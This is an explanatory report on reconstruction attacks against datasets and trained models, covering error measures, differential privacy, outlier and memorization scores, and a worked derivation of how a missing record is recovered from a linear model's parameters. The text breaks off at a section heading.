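# Why Reconstruction Attacks Expose Outlier Records More, and How to Report Inlier and Outlier Errors

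## Reconstruction attacks and how their errors are measured

A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the contents of a record from something computed from a dataset that includes it. A record is one row or example in the dataset and usually describes one person, such as a patient's age, weight, genotype and drug dose, or a single photograph. Hospitals, statistical agencies and companies often keep the records private and instead release something computed from them, such as a table of averages, a trained prediction model or a set of artificial records with similar statistics. Researchers in privacy and computer security run these attacks to find out how much of the original data an outsider can recover from such releases.

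### How a release carries information about a record

The simplest reconstruction attack uses only basic arithmetic. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, describe a city block with two residents, whose average age a statistical agency publishes as 35. The two ages must add up to 70, so a resident aged 30 can work out that the neighbour is 40, even though the agency published neither age. Real agencies publish many statistics about overlapping groups, and each statistic is one more equation that the true records must satisfy.

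Training searches for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that minimize the total error over all the training records, so the final parameters depend on every record. At the minimum, the records' gradients (how each record's error changes as the parameters change) sum to zero, so someone who knows all but one of them can calculate the missing one. For linear and logistic regression with an intercept term, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that the missing record can be recovered exactly this way, whether or not the model overfits.

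Gradients can expose training records even more directly. A gradient is the list of adjustments to the parameters that would reduce the error on a small batch of records. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data at home and send only gradients to a central server. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows that an observer who only watches this traffic can recover 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Its method solves for the images in closed form. Other attacks search for inputs whose gradient resembles the observed one, and they do much worse under realistic conditions. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), all three object detectors tested resisted such attacks in ordinary training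 mode, and resistance grew as the models came closer to those that companies deploy. The risk from a shared gradient therefore depends heavily on the attack and on the system.

### Four attacks on one patient table

Suppose a hospital has a table of patients who take warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The proper dose can differ tenfold between people. Each row gives a patient's age, height, weight, genotype and stable dose, and one of the rows belongs to a patient named Anna. The hospital trains a model to predict the dose and publishes the model.

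| Attack | What the attacker starts from | What the attacker tries to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Anna's complete row and access to the model | A yes or no: was Anna in the table? |
| Attribute inference | Anna's age, height, weight and dose, and access to the model | Anna's genotype |
| Model inversion, classic form | The model and a class, such as "high dose" | The look of a typical high-dose patient, who may match nobody |
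| Reconstruction | Anything computed from the table | Anna's whole row |

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the standard form of the table's first attack for trained models. The attacker trains a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on new ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem in their survey, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). Deciding between two candidate rows is much easier than producing the right row from scratch.

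The categories overlap. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) treats attribute inference as a special case of reconstruction in which only some fields count. Accurate reconstruction also allows membership inference because, as Balle and colleagues point out, an attacker who can rebuild the unknown row well enough can choose between two candidates for it by picking the one closer to the rebuilt row. A defence that defeats membership inference by a well-informed attacker therefore defeats accurate reconstruction too, though preventing accurate reconstruction does not necessarily prevent membership inference.

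### The first model inversion attacks

The warfarin table comes from a real case. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced the term "model inversion" for what the table above lists as attribute inference. They fitted a linear dosing model to 2,644 patients and then attacked it. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose, some background facts, and how common each value of each field is. For every possible genotype, the attacker fills in the missing field, runs the model, and checks how close the predicted dose is to the real one. The attacker weights each candidate by that fit and by how common its values are, then picks the genotype with the greatest total weight.

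For VKORC1, a gene that affects how the body responds to warfarin, the attack was up to 58% accurate, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than this baseline, which was 75% accurate. Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on patients whose data had not been used to train the model. Accuracy on VKORC1 was only 3 percentage points higher for the training patients, so most of the attack's success came from the general link between genes and dose. A patient who had stayed out of the study would have faced nearly the same exposure.

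A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, turned to models that return a confidence score with each answer. One target was a decision tree built on a survey of 553 people, which included a question about cheating on a partner. The researchers ran the attack on the 332 respondents who had answered both that question and one about how they liked their steak. The tree's public description listed how many respondents had followed each branch. With those counts, the attacker identified 21% of the people who had answered "yes" and made no false accusations. Overall accuracy was 86.4%, only slightly above the 82.9% from answering "no" for everybody, which suggests how much the choice of measure matters.

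Their other target was a face recognition model for 40 people. Starting from a blank image and a person's name, the attacker adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name. Online workers then used the resulting picture to try to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers nearly 95% of the time. The picture is a general likeness based on the model's class for that person, and doesn't necessarily match any of the person's seven training photographs.

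### What the attacker holds

Attackers in this literature differ mostly in what they already have. Black-box attackers can only query a model and read its outputs, while white-box attackers can download its parameters. A participant in federated learning may see gradients. Other attackers have no model, only a released table of synthetic records (artificial ones drawn from a model of the real data) or de-identified ones. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) survey attacks on such tables in *SoK*. They assume that the attacker also knows a few fields about the target, such as age, sex or postcode, which public records or social media could supply, and tries to infer the rest.

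The strongest common assumption is the informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target. Balle and colleagues, who formally defined this setting for reconstruction, also give the attacker the released parameters, the training algorithm and, optionally, side knowledge about the target. To attack a neural network, their adversary trains thousands of "shadow" models, each on the known records plus one stand-in for the missing record. The adversary then trains another network to predict the stand-in from a model's parameters.

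Almost no real attacker knows all records but one, and Balle and colleagues call their adversary unrealistic. They use it because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, assume the attacker also sees every intermediate update during training and knows the population the records came from. They then calculate a lower bound on the error of any possible attack.

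### Measures of error

Reconstruction error is the distance between the attacker's guess and the true record under a stated measure. Different measures can rank the same two guesses in opposite orders.

**Mean squared error** is the average of the squared differences between the attacker's guess and the true value in each field. Suppose Anna's age, height and weight, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker guesses 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, their squares are 0, 0.01 and 0.09, and the mean squared error is 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033. This average does not show that the attacker got Anna's age exactly right. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit model explanations, that a low or middling average can conceal perfect recovery of one sensitive field, so they recommend reporting success field by field.

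The **share recovered within a tolerance** is the fraction of records that the attacker guesses to within a margin set by the evaluator. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic tables, applies the margin to the sum of the absolute differences and sets it to a threshold τ times the number of fields. With three fields and τ = 0.1, the margin is 0.3. The guess about Anna is off by 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it fails. A guess that missed each field by 0.05 would be off by 0.15 and pass. If an attacker makes 15 guesses about a table of 40 patients, and 12 of them match 12 different patients within the margin, the attack has recovered 30% of the table with 80% precision. The attack in *Neighborhood Watch* recovered a quarter of one medical dataset at 80% precision.

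Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the chosen error margin, which no formula supplies. Balle and colleagues call this choice a policy question that depends on how much leakage would do real harm to the person. For their image experiments, they chose a cautious threshold, the distance from the target to the most similar image the attacker already had. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that threshold was a mean squared error of 0.0232, and their attack's average error was 0.0089. When the attacker did not know the released model's random starting parameters, the error rose to 0.0695, and the attack failed by this test.

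**Image similarity.** Squared error treats every pixel alike, and human eyes do not. Take a strip of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One reconstruction is uniformly brighter, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Another has flattened the strip into two blocks, at 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and the way the pixels vary together, and 1 means identical. Without the small stabilising constants that software adds, it is

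$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2},$$

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance and σ with two subscripts for the covariance. The brighter strip scores 0.98 and the flattened one 0.89. A newer measure, LPIPS, compares the internal features that a neural network computes from the two images, after tuning on human judgements of similarity.

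Each of these measures can mislead when used alone. Oksuz and colleagues note that a high SSIM may reflect a well-recovered background behind an unrecognisable face. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could get a low average distance by producing many near-copies of one training image. They therefore pair the distance with coverage, the fraction of training images that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction. If the training set has four images and all four reconstructions are closest to the same one, coverage is 25%.

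**Rarity-weighted score.** For fields with a limited set of values, such as a genotype, the obvious measure is the percentage of correct guesses. It flatters an attacker who always names the commonest value, as the 75% for CYP2C9 showed. Golob and colleagues use a score in which a correct guess of a rare value counts for more:

$$R = 100\times\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i]\cdot n/\text{count}(x_i)}{\sum_i n/\text{count}(x_i)}$$

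Here n is the number of records, count(xᵢ) is the number of records that share record i's true value, and the bold 1 equals one for a correct guess and zero otherwise. Suppose six of ten patients have genotype G/G, three have A/G and one has A/A. A correct guess has a weight of 10/6 for a G/G patient, 10/3 for an A/G patient and 10 for the A/A patient, so the denominator is 6 × 10/6 + 3 × 10/3 + 1 × 10 = 30. An attacker who always guesses G/G is right about six patients but scores 10/30, or 33.3%. An attacker who correctly guesses the A/A patient and three of the G/G patients is right about only four but scores 15/30, or 50%.

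The score is the attacker's success rate for each value, averaged over the values. Patients who share a value together contribute count × n/count = n to the denominator, so with C different values the denominator is C × n. Guessing the same value for everyone adds n to the numerator and scores 100/C whatever the distribution, hence the 33.3. If all six possible variants of CYP2C9 appear in a table, the guess that scored 75% in plain accuracy scores 16.7 here.

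### Differential privacy

The main formal defence against these attacks is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every output by at most a set factor. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the training of a model with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

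$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Anna's presence can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. A common looser version adds a tiny allowance δ to the right-hand side. The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total.

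The guarantee concerns probabilities of outputs, so turning ε into a reconstruction error takes further assumptions about the attacker. Kulynych and colleagues analyzed the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6. By one standard calculation, the release could improve an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Under their tighter bound, the improvement is at most 52 points, and less than 0.001 points for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

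In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that with differential privacy at ε of 1 or below, the attack could no longer predict VKORC1 better for training patients than for others. But in their simulated clinical trials, dosing models with ε of 5 or below raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26.

### From one figure to many records

A mean error or a single score summarizes a whole table, but the same attack can produce very different errors for a patient who resembles hundreds of others and a patient with a rare genotype and an extreme dose. This report covers why errors differ between records and when unusual records are more exposed. It also covers what to publish about typical records, unusual records, and what an attacker could have guessed without the release, so that readers of an error figure can tell how much the release gave away.

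## What makes a record an outlier

Comparing an attack's errors on typical and unusual patients requires a rule for sorting them, and different rules pick out different people. An outlier is a record that is unusual by a stated measure, and an inlier is typical by the same measure. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) illustrates that a distribution can be split in infinitely many ways that leave 95% of its probability among the inliers. In a table of ages, the outliers could be the oldest 5%, the youngest 2.5% together with the oldest 2.5%, or a thinly populated stretch in the middle. In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call outlier detection inherently subjective because the data come without correct answers.

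*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines an outlier score as a function of both a record and the dataset that contains it, so a 90-year-old scores high in a table of students and low in a table of nursing-home residents.

### Unusual features

In a prediction task, a model takes some fields of a record, called features, and predicts another, called the label. In the warfarin table, the features are age, height, weight and genotype, and the label is the dose. The simplest kind of outlier is a record whose features are far from everyone else's.

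One measure of a record's isolation is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. Szalai and Horváth (2026) note in *RIFT* that this comparison detects records that are isolated relative to their own neighbourhood, even when density varies across the dataset.

Asiaee and colleagues use a score that takes less computation. They divide each field into bins and find the share of records in each bin. A record's score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the shares for its bins. A patient whose genotype occurs in 10% of the table and whose age band holds 5% scores −ln 0.10 − ln 0.05 = 5.3. A patient with shares of 60% and 25% scores 1.9. Because the score treats each field separately, it misses rare combinations of common values. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 55 kg may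 each be fairly common, though hardly anyone has both.

### The Isolation Forest

An Isolation Forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the others. Liu, Ting and Zhou, who introduced the method in 2008, reasoned that anomalies are "few and different", so random cuts should separate them early. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the records.
2. Pick a field at random, and cut the subsample at a random value between that field's minimum and maximum.
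3. Cut each side again in the same way until every record stands alone, only identical records remain together, or the tree reaches a height limit.
4. Build many such trees, and average the number of cuts on the path to each record.

The default settings in Weka's *IsolationForest*, part of a machine-learning toolkit, are 100 trees and 256 records per tree. A formula then turns the average path length E[h(x)] into a score between 0 and 1:

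$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)},\qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}.$$

Here ψ is the size of the subsample, and H with subscript m is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The quantity c(ψ) is a typical path length for a random tree of that size, about 10.2 cuts for 256 records. A record with that path length scores 0.5. According to *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), a score near 1 indicates a probable outlier, and a score much smaller than 0.5 indicates an inlier.

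For a single field, Zheng and colleagues derived the exact average path length over infinitely many trees. It is a sum over the gaps between neighbouring values:

$$\text{average path length of }x=\sum_{\text{gaps}}\frac{\text{width of the gap}}{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the far end of the gap}}.$$

For five patients aged 60, 61, 62, 63 and 90, the first cut falls between 60 and 90. It has a 27 in 30 chance of landing above 63, which isolates the oldest patient immediately. By the formula, isolating that patient takes an average of 1/30 + 1/29 + 1/28 + 27/27 ≈ 1.1 cuts, while isolating the 62-year-old takes 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 27/28 ≈ 3.5. With c(5) = 2.57, their scores are 0.74 and 0.39.

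An Isolation Forest is weaker on a record that sits in a gap between two clusters, such as the only 45-year-old in a table of children and pensioners, because separating it takes a cut on each side. Zheng and colleagues proved that the gap the forest needs to detect such a record grows with the square root of the number of normal records. A nearest-neighbour measure needs a gap that depends on k instead, so it can do better, but only if the evaluator picks a suitable k.

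Golob and colleagues fit an Isolation Forest to only the public fields, which an attacker could learn elsewhere, and define outliers as the 10% of people it isolates most easily. This fixes who counts as an outlier before any attack.

### A label that does not fit

A record can have ordinary features but a surprising label. The label may be a clerical error, or the record may be a true exception, such as a patient whose genotype and weight suggest a low dose but who needs a high one. Finding such records requires comparing the label with a model's prediction, and the simplest measure is the residual, the difference between the two.

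In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) created both kinds of outlier by giving ordinary images wrong labels and by adding images from other datasets under labels from the original one. Neural networks with batch normalization, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals, fitted the wrong labels better than networks without it. The gap appeared in all five network designs and on all four datasets, so whether a model fits a given outlier depends partly on the model's design.

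### Small subgroups

Some people are typical of a group that has few members. In the 10,000 census records that Golob and colleagues attacked, American Indian and Alaska Native people made up 1.1%, or about 110 rows. These rows are easy to count if the table has a column for the group.

The groups that matter to a learning algorithm may not match any column in the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of examples as a mixture of subpopulations, much as photographs of birds mix species, camera angles and backgrounds. These subpopulations depend on how the algorithm represents the data and need not match any human category. Some contribute only one example to the training set, which isn't enough to tell whether the subpopulation is common enough to appear again or so rare that learning it is useless. Feldman argues that this is why accurate learners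 memorize both kinds.

### Hard to fit, or fitted only from memory

Other measures start from how models handle an example. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five of them on four image collections:

- how small a change to the image flips the model's answer;
- how far the answer shifts after further training on other images;
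- how well several models agree on the image;
- how confident those models are;
- how strict a differential privacy guarantee can become before models stop recognizing the image.

The five rankings correlated strongly, with some exceptions. Ordinary models were highly confident on some dress-like images labeled "shirt", but small changes to the images flipped the answer, and models trained with strong privacy misclassified them. Carlini and colleagues call these "memorized exceptions". They also considered two other measures but rejected the size of an example's gradient because it varied between trained models, and the order in which a model learns its examples because it varied between model designs.

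Feldman's memorization score isolates the contribution of the example itself. It is the probability that the model labels an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big(f_{\text{with }i}(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(f_{\text{without }i}(x_i)=y_i\big).$$

Example i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ. Its memorization score is the probability that a model trained on the whole training set predicts yᵢ from xᵢ, minus the probability that a model trained by the same procedure without example i does. The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. If 98 of 100 models classify a photograph correctly after training with it, and 12 of 100 do after training without it, the score is 0.86. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score is above a fixed level such as 0.5. A photograph that models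 get wrong either way scores 0, even though it is the hardest kind to fit.

Computing the score directly is rarely practical. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that a standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 training runs without each example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 models, each example is present for about 2,800 and absent for about 1,200, so the same models can be used to estimate every example's score. These estimates apply to a training set 30% smaller than the full one.

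On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, 32% scored at least 0.3. The high-scoring images that Feldman and Zhang examined were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

The score concerns only the label, but reconstruction attacks usually target the features. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assigned every ImageNet training image a random extra label and trained a small add-on layer to predict it from the network's internal signals. By the end of training, the layer got about 70% of these labels right, but it failed on an untrained network. Random labels have nothing to do with an image's content, so the trained network's signals must have differed enough between images to tell most of them apart.

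*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) adapts the score to generative models, which produce new records and need no labels. The adapted score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a record after training with it, minus the logarithm after training without it. A score of 10 means that training on the record made it about 22,000 times as likely. In the paper's experiments, highly memorized images were not necessarily outliers, as the model often gave them probabilities no lower than those of other images.

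### Four hard cases

The measures agree on a 90-year-old patient with a rare genotype and a dose that nobody would predict. They disagree on the records below.

| Record | Unusual features? | Label does not fit? | Small subgroup? | Hard to fit? | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph with a wrong label | No | Yes | No | Yes | High if the model learns the label, otherwise near 0 |
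| A strange record that appears fifty times | Depends on the measure | No | Yes | No | Near 0 |
| A person unusual in public fields and ordinary in hidden ones | Yes in the public fields only | No | Often | Usually not | Usually low for a hidden field |
| An extreme point exactly on the fitted line | Yes | No | Yes, alone in its region | No | 0 |

A clear photograph of a cat might be mislabeled "dog". Models trained without it predict "cat", so the second probability in Feldman's formula is close to 0. A large network that perfectly fits its training data predicts "dog" after training on the photograph, so the score is close to 1. A simple model may still predict "cat", in which case the score is close to 0 and the residual stays large.

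If a table of 10,000 records contains fifty copies of a strange record, the ten nearest neighbours of each copy are other copies at distance zero. With k = 10, the strange record therefore looks like the most typical one in the table. With k = 100, about half the neighbours are far away, so it looks like an outlier. An Isolation Forest usually flags it because a subsample of 256 records contains only 1.3 copies on average.

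If a record appears fifty times, removing one copy leaves 49 others with the same label, so the memorization score is close to 0. With only two copies, the exact score is also about 0, but the 70% method can give about 0.3, because about 30% of the models that lack one copy also lack the other. If all fifty rows describe one patient's visits, the meaningful test is to remove all fifty. A low score also doesn't guarantee that a generative model won't reproduce the record, since van den Burg and Williams expect duplicates to gain weight in the model and appear more often in its output.

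A record can be an outlier in its public fields but not in its hidden ones. For example, someone with a rare combination of age and ethnicity may have a common income and job. Golob and colleagues fit their Isolation Forest to the public fields, so it flags this person, while one fitted to the hidden fields would not. The distinction affected which attacks worked on TabDDPM, a generator of synthetic tables. Golob and colleagues tried to detect its training records with two tests, one based on how well an attack reconstructed a record and the other on how close the nearest synthetic row was. People whom only the reconstruction test ranked as likely members of the training data tended to have common hidden values, and 19% of them were outliers in their public fields, compared with 10% overall. People whom only the distance test ranked that way tended to have rare hidden values, and 2% of them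 were outliers in their public fields.

Suppose a hospital fits a straight line that predicts dose from weight, and one patient weighs 180 kg and takes exactly the dose on the line. The patient's error is zero, so the gradient of their squared error is also zero, and the other patients' gradients already sum to zero. The hospital would therefore get the same line without this patient. The equivalent of Feldman's score for a numerical label is the change in the patient's error when the patient is left out of the fit, which is 0 here. But the patient has high leverage, which measures how strongly a record's features allow it to pull a fitted linear model towards itself.

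### What each measure costs

Measures of unusual features need only the table, so a hospital can compute them before it trains any model. The binned score takes little more than one count per field, and the time an Isolation Forest takes grows in proportion to the number of records. Checking every pair of records for nearest-neighbour distances takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 records and about 5 billion for 100,000. The scores can reveal private information, so Asiaee and colleagues compute theirs with differential privacy. Leverage needs no labels but assumes a linear model.

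Computing memorization scores requires thousands of trained models, while computing residuals requires only one. Feldman and Zhang tried training only a network's last layer each time, which was 720 times faster but found just 38 images with scores above 0.25 instead of 18,099. Scores from different network designs agreed well when the designs were similarly accurate, so the scores that Feldman and Zhang published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet can serve as a rough guide for other networks. A hospital has no published scores for its own patients, but 4,000 training runs would take well under an hour for a small model that trains in a fraction of a second.

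Data importance, another measure that takes a lot of computation, is how much an example improves accuracy on other examples. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, report that computing it for CIFAR-10 by removing one image at a time takes over 80 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. They used a faster approximation and found that important images tended to be easier to fit, so a ranking by importance can't replace a ranking by unusualness. Importance also depends on the rest of the dataset. When they removed the most important images, others became important, much as removing the most exposed records can expose new ones (the "privacy onion effect").

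## How an unusual record leaves its trace in a linear model

A patient of ordinary weight with an unexpected dose shifts a hospital's fitted line of dose against weight, but a 180 kg patient whose dose lies exactly on the line does not. Linear models are simple enough that we can calculate how far each record shifts the published parameters and how precisely an attacker can reconstruct the record from that shift.

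### Isolating the missing record

The hospital fits its dosing model by least squares, which chooses the parameters θ that minimize the sum of squared errors over all patients. Let x be the list of a patient's features, with a constant 1 first for the intercept, and let y be the dose. The model predicts xᵀθ, the sum of each feature times its parameter. The patient's residual is e = y − xᵀθ.

Apart from a constant factor, each record's gradient is its features multiplied by its residual. The gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so

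$$\sum_{\text{all patients}} x_j\,e_j=0.$$

Suppose that an informed adversary has every record except Anna's. From the other records, the attacker calculates two sums, A = Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ and b = Σ xⱼyⱼ. The other patients' share of the total above is then b − Aθ. Anna's share must cancel it, so

$$A\theta-b=x\,e,$$

where x and e now belong to Anna. The attacker can compute everything on the left. The right side is Anna's list of features multiplied by her residual, and because the list begins with 1, its first entry is the residual itself. Dividing the other entries by the first gives her age, height, weight and genotype. Adding the residual to the model's prediction for those features gives her dose.

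The division fails only if the residual is exactly zero. Otherwise, the attacker recovers the whole record exactly, whether the patient is typical or extreme and whether the residual is 3 or 0.0001. Unusual records are therefore no more exposed than ordinary ones when the attacker has the exact parameters.

### Other linear models

The proof by Balle and colleagues covers a wider family of models. A generalized linear model passes xᵀθ through a fixed function, such as the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn it into a probability. Training may also add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which discourages large parameters. The equation becomes

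$$\lambda\theta-\sum_{\text{known}}x_j\,e_j=x\,e,$$

and the attacker divides by the first entry as before. The paper's printed formula for the label contains a slip, since with λ = 0 it returns the model's own prediction. The correct label is the prediction plus the first entry of the left side. When λ is positive, moving the known records to the right and dividing by λ gives θ as a sum of records, each multiplied by eⱼ/λ. This multiplier is the record's dual weight, the coefficient with which it enters the learned parameters.

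The attack works only if training reached a unique minimum, but any algorithm that reaches it will do. If training stops early, the gradients do not sum to zero, and the remainder enters the attacker's equation as an error. The attack also requires that exactly one record be missing. If two are missing, the left side of the equation is a sum of two scaled records, and there are more unknowns than equations.

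The intercept matters for the same reason. A model with d parameters gives d equations. With an intercept, there are also d unknowns: d − 1 features and a label. Without one, there are d features and a label, so there is one more unknown than there are equations. Balle and colleagues give a second attack for linear regression in that case. It requires the attacker to know the label, and it leads to a quadratic equation that gives two candidate records.

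### Two versions of a model

An attacker who knows none of the other records can obtain nearly the same equation from a deletion. Suppose Anna asks the hospital to remove her record, and the hospital refits the model without it. The new parameters θ⁻ satisfy Aθ⁻ = b, so subtracting the two equations gives

$$A(\theta-\theta^-)=x\,e.$$

The attacker no longer needs b. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimate A from public records of the same population. Their A includes the deleted record, which changes only the number that multiplies x. Dividing by the intercept's entry then removes both the unknown scale and the residual, so errors in the estimate of A do no more harm when the residual is small.

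Bertran and colleagues tested this on income data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They removed one person at a time from a linear model with a penalty and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. These models explained only 28–31% of the variation in income, and a strong membership inference attack on linear models from the same survey did little better than random guessing. The reconstruction attack was less accurate for logistic regression, where the equation holds only approximately, but still recovered many records closely.

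### Four patients and a little noise

Small errors in the parameters break the symmetry between typical and unusual records. Suppose the hospital adds random noise to each parameter before publishing the model. The attacker now computes

$$A(\theta+\text{noise})-b=x\,e+A\cdot\text{noise}.$$

The last term depends on the known records and the noise, not on Anna. Her features are multiplied by her residual, so a larger residual makes them easier to distinguish from the same noise.

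In one example, a model predicts dose from weight alone, and the attacker knows 99 of the patients. Weight is scaled to have mean 0 and mean square 1 among these patients, so a weight of 5 is five standard deviations above average. Dose also has mean 0 among them, and weight does not predict it, so the line fitted to them is zero everywhere. Here A multiplies each parameter by 99 and b is zero, so the attacker multiplies the two published parameters by 99. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise in each entry of the result has a standard deviation of 0.099.

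For a hundredth patient with weight w and dose y, solving the equations gives an intercept of y/(100 + w²) and a slope of wy/(100 + w²). The attacker estimates w by dividing the second noisy entry by the first. When the noise is small compared with the residual, the standard deviation of the error in w is approximately

$$\frac{0.099\,\sqrt{1+w^2}}{|e|}.$$

| Weight and dose | Leverage | Residual | Intercept and slope before noise | Approximate error in recovered weight |
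|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.0010 and 0.0005 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.012 | 2.96 | 0.0299 and 0.0150 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.208 | 2.38 | 0.0240 and 0.1200 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.208 | 0 | 0 and 0 | no estimate possible |

The patient with weight 0.5 and dose 0.1 is ordinary, and the noise is as large as the residual. The attacker gets the sign of the residual wrong about one time in six, and the recovered weight is sometimes far off, so 1.1 understates the typical error. Guessing the average weight of 0 would miss by only 0.5. If the dose were 3 and the weight the same, the error would fall to 0.04.

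Rounding has a similar effect. If the hospital adds no noise but publishes its parameters to three decimal places, the ordinary patient's parameters round to 0.001 and 0.000, and the attacker recovers a weight of 0. The parameters for the patients with dose 3 round to 0.030 and 0.015, or 0.024 and 0.120, and the attacker recovers their weights of 0.5 and 5 exactly.

Each record is also harder to reconstruct in a larger dataset, because A grows with the number of known patients. With 9,999 known patients and the same noise, the error for the patient with weight 0.5 and dose 3 rises from 0.04 to about 3.7.

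### What leverage does to the residual

The patient with weight 5 and dose 3 is the most unusual in the table, but the attacker recovers this patient's weight less precisely than that of the patient with weight 0.5 and the same dose. One cause is the division. Noise in the estimated residual shifts the recovered weight in proportion to the weight itself. The other cause is leverage, which for a record with features x is

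$$h=x^\top\left(A+xx^\top\right)^{-1}x.$$

It lies between 0 and 1. In this example it equals (1 + w²)/(100 + w²), so it depends on the patient's weight but not on the dose.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use a classical identity that links leverage to the residual. If e₋ is the patient's error under a model fitted without that patient, then

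$$e=(1-h)\,e_-.$$

Both patients with dose 3 have an error of 3 under the line fitted to the other 99 patients. Including the record of the patient with weight 0.5 in the fit lowers the error by about 1%, to 2.96. Including the record of the patient with weight 5, which has a leverage of 0.208, lowers the error to 3 × (1 − 0.208) = 2.38, because an extreme point pulls the line more strongly towards itself.

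A more extreme weight shrinks the residual more. At weight 30 and dose 3, leverage is 0.90, the residual is only 0.30, and the error in the recovered weight is about 10. The effect on the slope rises from 0.12 at weight 5 to a peak of 0.15 at weight 10, then falls to 0.09 at weight 30. This rise and fall is also why the attack without an intercept produces two candidates. If the line must pass through zero, a patient with dose 3 gives a slope of 0.121 at either weight 5 or weight 19.8, so an attacker who knows the dose cannot tell from the slope which weight is real.

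Leverage has the opposite effect on membership inference, since many such attacks look at how much lower a record's error is when it was in the training data. For the patient with weight 0.5 and dose 3, including the record lowers the squared error from 9 to 8.78. For the patient with weight 5 and dose 3, it falls from 9 to 5.65, a drop 15 times as large. Dorseuil and colleagues derived the average drop for a regression with normally distributed features:

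$$\text{average drop}\approx\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\bar h}{n-p}.$$

Here n is the number of records, p is the number of parameters, ε is the record's distance from the true line, and h̄ measures how far its features are from the population's centre. A record is most exposed when its features are far from the centre and the model predicts it badly. The patient who is easiest to detect in the training data may therefore not be the one whose features an attacker recovers most precisely.

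### Fisher information loss

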